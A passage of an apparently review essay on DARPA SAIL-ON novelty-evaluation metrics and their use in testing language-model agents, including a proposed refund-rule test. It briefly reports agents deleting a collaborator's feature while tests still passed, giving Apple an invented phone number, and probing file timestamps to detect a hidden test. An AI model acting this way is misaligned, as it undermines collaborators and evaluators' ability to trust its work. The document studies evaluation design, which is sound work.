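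The diversity figures are even less comparable, because the researchers calculated entropy from different things in each domain. In Monopoly they used each player's chance of winning, in PolyCraft the amount of information needed to describe each object, and in CartPole the values of the observations. They also interpreted similar results differently, taking an entropy of about 0.9 as a sign of high complexity in Monopoly but 0.925 as a sign of low diversity in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

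Their case studies do not include the smart home, so they can't show how it compares with Monopoly. They also don't check any complexity value against the scores of SAIL-ON's agents. They leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average.

### The smallest agent that can do the task

Two of the researchers had also developed a measure that starts from agents instead of states. Pereyda and Holder (2022), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, treat a domain as complex if only a large agent can do well in it. For every level of performance, they look for the smallest agent that reaches it, and then add up the sizes:

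- Complexity = ∫ MDL(smallest agent that achieves performance *V*) d*V*, from the lowest to the highest achievable *V*

An agent's minimum description length (MDL) is the length of its shortest complete description. Suppose a network with 1,000 adjustable numbers can reach any score up to half the maximum, and higher scores require one with 5,000. The complexity is then 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 5,000 = 3,000.

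Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so Pereyda and Holder trained many neural networks of random sizes and estimated the curve from their scores. Of the five domains, they found CartPole the least complex and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the most complex. Complexity also rose when they added classes to an image task or made each push on the cart stronger.

In the 2025 paper, Pereyda and Holder found that this measure tended to rise as they increased gravity in CartPole, while entropy tended to fall. They also copied all the images in a dataset several times, which adds no new information. Entropy grew with each copy, but their measure stayed about the same. They concluded that theirs is the better measure of complexity.

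The measure has an advantage in these tests because it uses agents' scores, so it rises almost by definition when stronger gravity makes small networks fail. It therefore describes how hard a domain was for one family of neural networks and doesn't predict how a different kind of agent will do. Several SAIL-ON agents relied on planning, and a short planning program might solve a task that a neural network must be large to solve.

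Pereyda and Holder also had to turn CartPole into a classification task to compare it with image datasets. They recorded a trained agent playing and asked the networks to name the action the agent took in each situation. This removes much of the difference between acting and classifying, because a wrong answer does not leave the network with a falling pole to correct.

The results are also only relative. In 2022, Pereyda and Holder scaled the complexities of the five domains they compared so that they added up to 1, so adding a sixth domain would change the other five values. They suggested measuring a large set of domains to create a fixed scale, and in 2025 they still listed this as future work.

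### Weighting tests by complexity

The 2025 paper combines many tests into one score, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Each test is represented by a point in a space. The point's distance from the origin is the test's complexity, and the distance between two points reflects how dissimilar their tests are. An agent's score on a test moves that test's point closer to the origin, and AIQ is the volume that the points and the origin enclose. A near-copy of an existing test adds almost no volume, so designers can't change AIQ much by repeating a challenge.

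Pereyda and Holder used AIQ to score their baseline and agents from four other institutions in CartPole3D. The developers of the other agents did not know the novelties in advance. The tests used the easy versions of three novelties, which added wind, pushed the balls toward the tip of the pole, or introduced more balls over time. The baseline had the lowest average PTI of the five systems but ranked higher under AIQ. Pereyda and Holder suggest that some of the other agents may not generalize as well as expected.

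The change in ranking probably has little to do with complexity. If three tests occupy three dimensions, the volume is the product of the agent's three scores multiplied by a constant. The complexity and similarity of the tests affect only that constant, which is the same for every agent. An agent with PTIs of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.25 has a higher average than the baseline, which by definition has 0.50 on every test, but its product is lower (0.105 compared with 0.125). AIQ would rank the baseline higher because the other agent scored very low on one test, however complex that test is.

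### Scenario Zero

The program's last domain was a military simulation, which again raised the problem of comparing scores across domains. Chadwick and colleagues illustrate the novelty they had in mind with NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia, when Serbian missiles and guns forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find.

Their first test, Scenario Zero, is much simpler. An AI agent controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. The simulation runs a series of battles, which correspond to episodes, and after a certain number of them it introduces the novelty, which is a longer missile range. An agent that doesn't notice the change keeps sending jets along the old route and losing them.

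| Result | Score | Target destroyed? | Friendly losses | Within the time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 | Yes | None | Yes |
| Abort | 0.5 | No | None | Yes |
| Fail | 0 | No | One or more | No |

A mission that runs out of time scores 0, even without losses. The scale has no score for a mission that destroys the target but loses the jet.

This scale, unlike a simple win rate, rewards an agent for recognizing that it should stop. A Monopoly agent gets no credit for limiting its losses. NRP is one score divided by another, so it rewards caution only if the underlying score does.

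Giving half a point for aborting also determines how much risk an agent should take. To maximize its average score, an agent should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 50%, because an agent that wins half its missions and loses a jet in the other half averages 0.5, the same as one that always turns back. A commander who would accept only a 10% risk of losing a jet would need to give 0.9 for aborting.

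Chadwick and colleagues also infer from the result whether the agent accurately detected the novelty. They take an abort or a win to mean that it did, and a failure to mean that it did not. This inference is unreliable because an agent might abort every mission, or fly a route that happens to avoid the longer-range missiles. In SAIL-ON's other domains, some agents had already done well after changes they never detected. Chadwick and colleagues did plan to measure the share of correctly detected trials separately, which would reveal such cases if the agent had to report novelty explicitly.

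### Did the final military evaluation take place?

In an October 2022 talk, Chadwick and colleagues presented a "capstone" scenario in which the agent's map of dangerous areas assumes that missiles have a shorter range than they really do. They still described comparing agents as future work. Their 2023 paper gives the scoring rules but no agents' scores, and mentions that a more complex scenario was in preparation.

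The program required every agent to handle the military domain by the end, which suggests that the evaluation went ahead, but it is unclear how the agents scored. Their scores could show whether the agents that did best in games also did best in a domain they weren't built for.

### Which comparisons are fair?

The safest comparison is between agents that faced the same trials in the same domain, because the choice of baseline doesn't affect how they rank. According to Pereyda and Holder, four outside institutions tested agents in CartPole3D and two in ViZDoom, but only one did so in the smart home, so that domain has no ranking of outside agents.

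Averaging NRP over several domains is much riskier, because the choice of baseline can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose agent X wins 91% of its Monopoly games after a novelty and agent Y wins 65%, while in CartPole3D X has an NRP of 0.60 and Y has 0.95.

| Monopoly baseline | Agent | NRP in Monopoly | NRP in CartPole3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 65% | X | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
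| Wins 65% | Y | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Wins 80% | X | 1.14 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Wins 80% | Y | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Replacing the weaker baseline with the stronger one moves the higher average from agent X to agent Y, even though both agents played the same way. With either baseline, X is better at Monopoly and Y is better at CartPole3D.

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two NRPs multiplied together, would solve this problem because a different baseline would change both agents' results by the same factor, leaving Y ahead. But it does not correct for luck or for how much a novelty can lower scores, and a zero in one domain makes the combined score zero.

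Evaluators can also count the domains in which one agent beats another, as long as both were tested in the same domains. This avoids treating a point in Monopoly as equal to a point in CartPole3D, but it ignores the size of each win. PTI shows whether an agent beat the baseline in each domain, but a PTI of 0.6 in two domains does not mean the agent handled novelty equally well in both.

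## Which of these methods carry over to testing today's AI agents?

SAIL-ON's agents were mostly planners and classifiers written for games, sensor data or images. Most agents that researchers test in 2026 are language models that write code, operate a computer or deal with customers through software tools. Five features of the SAIL-ON design could apply to them:

- People other than the agent's developers design the test.
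- The developers don't know what will change.
- Neither the developers nor the agent knows when it will change.
- The change comes partway through and lasts.
- Noticing the change and coping with it get separate scores.

None of the five recent tests compared below has all of these features.

### Five recent tests compared

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents grid games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, rules and aim. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes AutumnBench, which lets an agent explore a small grid world and then changes one of its rules. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) alters a software project while a coding agent is working on it. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 28 tools with meaningless names and reassigns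 a quarter of the names after each task. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) takes command-line tasks that a model has already solved and breaks something the model's solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only.

| Test | Outside designers | Secret content | Secret timing | Lasting change midway | Separate score for noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
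| *ARC-AGI-3* | Yes | Yes, for 110 of 135 games | No, the game is new from the start | No | No |
| Warrier and colleagues | Yes | Partly, some problems are private | Yes | Yes | Yes, but none for coping with the change |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Partly, the code is public and some changes arrive as messages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Toh and colleagues | Yes | Partly, the code is public but the names are random | No, always between tasks | Yes, four times | Indirectly |
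| Singh and colleagues | Partly, one tested model wrote the changes | Yes, for the agent | No, from the start | No | Yes, from a judge model |

ARC-AGI-3 has the strictest secrecy. Only 25 of its games are public, while the foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models over the internet and keeps the last 55 for a competition. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), competition agents run in a sealed environment with no network access, much as the Monopoly agents ran on the evaluators' own computers. Commercial models run on their developers' servers, which receive every screen of the game, and the foundation accepts a small risk of leaks from those servers.

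This secrecy has the same drawback as SAIL-ON's. *Schema* (2026) reports results on the 25 public games because the others are not available for general academic use. But the foundation does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human play.

ARC-AGI-3 also uses a baseline that does not depend on any AI system. Ten members of the public try each game. The agent's score on a level is the ratio of a good human player's number of actions to the agent's, squared, so an agent that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25%. Since the agent knows that everything is new, the test measures how efficiently it learns an unfamiliar world. It can't show whether the agent would notice a change in a familiar one.

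### Using each agent as its own baseline

SWE-Shift fixes a weakness in SAIL-ON's two main response measures, which ignore how well the agent itself did before the change. Huang and colleagues let an agent work on a task, save everything at a scheduled point, and then run it twice from that saved state, once undisturbed and once with a change to something relevant to the task. They repeat this at nine points in each of 120 scenarios. Every change must be able to break a solution that would otherwise have worked, which rules out nuisance novelties, and must leave at least one way to finish the task.

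The retention rate is the share of an agent's successes in undisturbed continuations that it repeats in the paired changed ones. One system succeeded in 67% of undisturbed continuations and 25% of changed ones. It succeeded in both in 20% of pairs, so its retention rate was 20 ÷ 67, or about 30%.

Some of that loss may be due to chance. In more than 4% of the pairs, the same system succeeded only in the changed continuation, which suggests that its results vary from run to run. Its retention rate would then be below 100% even if nothing changed. Running two unchanged continuations from each saved state would measure that baseline rate.

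Evaluators also need to check that an agent has not dealt with a change by undoing it. In one SWE-Shift case, a collaborator added a feature to the project while the agent was fixing a bug. The agent used the feature at first and later deleted it. All 39 original tests passed, and only an additional check for the collaborator's work revealed the deletion.

### How does a language model report a change?

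SAIL-ON's agents used a yes-or-no signal to report novelty, but language-model agents have no standard equivalent. A model that gets an odd error may mention it to the user, note it in its reasoning or work around it without comment. If evaluators give the model a way to report changes, they also hint to it that something may change.

Warrier and colleagues tell the agent that a rule will change and ask it to name the step at which this happens. Naming the exact step earns full credit, a later step earns partial credit, and an earlier step earns none. This single score counts the changes an agent misses, which SAIL-ON's average delay leaves out. But the agent knows a change is coming, so it only has to work out when. The benchmark's planning tasks take place in the unchanged world, so they don't measure how well the agent copes with the change.

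Singh and colleagues have a second language model read the record of each run, so they need no button. The second model labels whether the agent came across the change, observed it, recognized it, diagnosed it and revised its strategy. Two of the tested models recognized the change in about 80% of runs, but one went on to revise its strategy in 78% and the other in only 47%.

They also ran each changed task with the change disclosed in the instructions, as in SAIL-ON's "given detection" condition. The models then recovered an average of 72% of the performance they had lost, so knowing about a change is not always enough to deal with it.

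Two weaknesses would be easy to fix. First, the judge labeled only runs that contained a change, so the published labels can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Applying the judge to the unchanged tasks would make that possible. Second, the same model, GPT-5.5, wrote the changes, solved the tasks to check them and judged the runs, while also being one of the seven models under test. Singh and colleagues kept a change only if GPT-5.5 could solve the altered task at least once. DARPA had tried to prevent this kind of subtle bias by separating the teams.

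Toh and colleagues infer whether an agent has noticed a change by counting how often it calls a tool by an outdated name. This count is informative only alongside the completion rate, just as an average detection delay is misleading if it ignores missed changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no outdated calls after the names changed, but it also failed to complete any of its 20 sessions and usually gave up early.

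A more useful idea in ScrambleToolBench is to calculate how few extra actions recovery could take. The seven reassigned names move around a single loop, so an agent that already knows what every tool does can trace the loop and find a missing tool with at most six extra calls. On average, it should need 4.25 extra actions per change. In its successful sessions, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 81 actions without changes and 152 with four changes, or roughly 18 extra per change. Part of the gap between 4.25 and 18 comes from tools it had not yet explored, but the calculation still provides a standard for judging recovery without a baseline agent.

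Some research on reinforcement learning still uses measures close to SAIL-ON's. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the detection delay in episodes, the number of runs with a detection, and the number of alarms raised before the change. Designers of language-model tests could use the same three numbers once they decide what counts as an alarm.

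### Training data, updates and recognizable tests

The "novel" rule may already be in a language model's training data, which probably covers Monopoly house rules, loaded dice and many shops' refund policies. A familiar rule can still test whether the model detects that the rule now applies, but it is a weaker test of whether the model can work out something new. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using deadlines, thresholds and labels invented for a fictional airline. Toh and colleagues go further and remove every meaningful name.

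The model may also have trained on the test itself. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Gemini 3 used the correct color code for an earlier ARC test even though the prompt had not mentioned the code or the test. The foundation therefore made its private games unlike the public ones.

Giving developers the novelty generator, as DARPA first planned, is riskier for agents that learn from large numbers of examples. Singh and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on 8,000 ordinary tasks and another on 8,000 tasks, half of which their generator had altered. Success on new altered tasks rose from 11% to between 28% and 30%. When they applied the same generator to a different benchmark, success rose only from 2.7% to between 4% and 5%. Practice helped, but a developer who trained on the evaluators' generator could report a gain that largely disappears on other benchmarks.

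Developers also update their models often, so a baseline from March may be out of date by June. Devanathan and colleagues handle this by running every support agent and simulated customer in their test on one fixed model. For comparisons over several years, a downloaded open-weight model would be safer than a hosted one, because the developer can't change or withdraw a copy that has already been downloaded.

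Finally, a capable model may work out that it is being tested. In Context2Agent Bench, "builder" agents read a company's documents, create a customer-support agent and update it as policies change. Devanathan and colleagues gave all the documents the same modification time so that edited pages would not stand out. One builder still inspected the timestamps down to the nanosecond, and another mentioned a "hidden test" 86 times. Kejriwal and Thomas had asked the developers of Monopoly-playing agents not to exploit such cues, but evaluators can't rely on such a request when an agent looks for cues unprompted.

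Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, tell the agent about the test because they consider it increasingly futile to hide one from the best models. They argue that an agent that completes a task has shown the ability whether or not it knew about the test. This is convincing when the test measures how well an agent copes with a change, but less so when it measures whether the agent notices one, because an agent on the alert may check things it would normally ignore. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent that it is being tested but not that anything will change.

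### A refund rule that changes without notice

Customer service would suit a SAIL-ON-style test because policies change often and software can check the result. *PolicyBank* (2026) already adds policy updates to τ-bench, an established customer-service test, with follow-up tasks that check whether the agent has adapted. SAIL-ON could add a hidden starting point for each change and a definition of what counts as an alarm.

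Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days. In each trial, an agent serves 100 customers in turn and keeps notes between them, since it couldn't notice a lasting change if it started afresh with every customer. At some point, the payment system begins to decline refunds on anything bought more than 14 days ago, although the written policy is still 30 days. The error message is the same as for an occasional card failure, so one declined refund means little, but several for purchases between 15 and 30 days old are good evidence of a change. The agent should then stop promising these refunds and pass the customers to a human, which its instructions have allowed from the start.

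An outside team would choose the new rule and keep it from the agent's developers. The team would introduce the change at a random customer between the 21st and the 60th, and include some trials where nothing changes. These steps would expose an agent that always reports a change at a fixed time. The team would also erase the agent's notes before each trial.

Every trial would give the agent a form for telling a supervisor that the shop's rules or systems no longer match the instructions. The first form the agent submits would count as its alarm, and a separate score would record whether it identified the 14-day limit. Passing one customer to a human would not count as an alarm. Because the form is itself a hint, the evaluators should leave it out of some additional trials and have a judge model read the records of those trials instead.

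The evaluators should count the delay in both customers and affected refund requests. If one customer in five wants a refund on a purchase between 15 and 30 days old, an agent that takes 15 customers to notice the change has seen only about three affected requests.

The test would also have two baselines. The evaluators could save the agent's state just before the change and continue from there both with and without the change, as in SWE-Shift, to measure how much the change hurts this agent's performance. They could also run the same version of the model without letting it keep notes between customers. It would keep promising refunds it can't deliver, and the agent's lead over it would show how much adapting helps.

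The affected customers need their own score, because an agent that handles all of them wrongly and 90% of the others correctly would still score 72% overall. Devanathan and colleagues scored changed rules separately from entirely new ones. Agents that searched the company's original documents, which still included the old versions of the rules, did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on new ones, while agents with rewritten notes did only 3 to 7 points worse.

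### How many trials would this take?

The uncertainty in a detection rate is greatest when the true rate is 50%. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the evaluators need:

- Trials = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 96

If the agent correctly detects the change in 48 of 96 trials, its true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Narrowing that range to between 45% and 55% would take about 384 trials.

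False alarms need trials without a change. If the agent raises no alarm in 60 of them, the upper limit *p* on its false-alarm rate, with 95% confidence, comes from:

- (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 4.9%

A single false alarm in the 60 trials would raise the limit to about 7.7%. These rates are per trial of 100 customers. Sixty trials without a false alarm cover 6,000 customers, so the limit is about one false alarm per 2,000 customers. An agent that serves 1,000 customers a day could pass this test and still send its supervisor a false alarm every other day.

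The 96 trials would also measure only how well the agent detects this one refund rule. To learn about changed rules in general, the evaluators might use 24 different rules with four trials each. If the four trials for a rule always gave the same result, they would provide no more information than one trial, and the margin of error would be about 20 points instead of 10. The evaluators would then learn more by adding rules than by running more trials of each.

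The 156 trials involve 15,600 conversations, not counting the baselines. This is practical, since Devanathan and colleagues graded 15,571. One of their agent designs cost about $0.16 per customer to run. At that rate, the agent's share of the total cost would be about $2,500.

### Long tasks in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world evaluation" differently from SAIL-ON. They mean giving an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world, and studying in detail what it does. Nobody inserts a change on purpose, and people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being studied.

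In their first case, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. A person had to step in once, avoidably, when the agent could not find login details it had already received. The agent also gave Apple a made-up phone number. The whole task cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had approved it.

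Such a test has fully outside designers, because neither the researchers nor the agent's developers controlled Apple's review. It can reveal problems that no novelty team would have thought of. But a single run can't provide a detection rate or false-alarm rate, and Kapoor and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for comparing agents. Reading the records is also unreliable, since the researchers did not discover the invented phone number until a later review.

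Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers release their records, which SAIL-ON's evaluators could not do without exposing novelties they planned to reuse. The two methods could be used in sequence, with researchers first watching agents on real tasks to find out what goes wrong and novelty designers then turning those problems into repeatable hidden changes.

### Forgetting old skills and getting better at change

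DARPA's earlier Lifelong Learning Machines program (L2M) dealt with agents that learn one task after another. Its researchers focused particularly on catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys an old skill. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) describes five systems, each with its own domain. A team led by the University of Pennsylvania, for example, worked on robots that search simulated surroundings. The researchers developed measures that would apply in every domain, and thresholds that a system had to reach to count as a lifelong learner.

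SAIL-ON's main measures had no fixed pass mark of this kind. A threshold is useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent, although with only one system per domain it is hard to tell a good learner from an easy domain. The concern with forgetting carries over more directly. In the refund example, evaluators could check whether the agent still handles late deliveries correctly after it has learned the 14-day limit. They could also restore the 30-day limit and see how soon the agent goes back to granting refunds between days 15 and 30. SAIL-ON never tested a return to the old rules, because each trial had a single lasting change.

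Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that a fully developed system should be "antifragile," meaning that it adapts quickly to harmful events and becomes better at handling them, as the immune system does. An agent that only returns to its earlier performance after each change would not meet this standard.

SAIL-ON's measures could not detect this, because even an NRP above 1 can have other causes. An agent that restored its saved state before each trial, as Washington State instructed, also could not carry over what it had learned about handling novelty. To measure antifragility, evaluators would have to let an agent keep its memory through a series of different changes, in random order, and compare it with a copy whose memory they erase after each change. If the agent with the memory handles the tenth change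 better than the copy does, it has learned something about handling change in general. The changes would have to vary in timing as well as type, or the agent might only learn the test's patterns.

ScrambleToolBench comes close to this design, because its tool names move four times in a session, always in the same pattern. Toh and colleagues found that agents generally did not learn the pattern and use it to recover faster.
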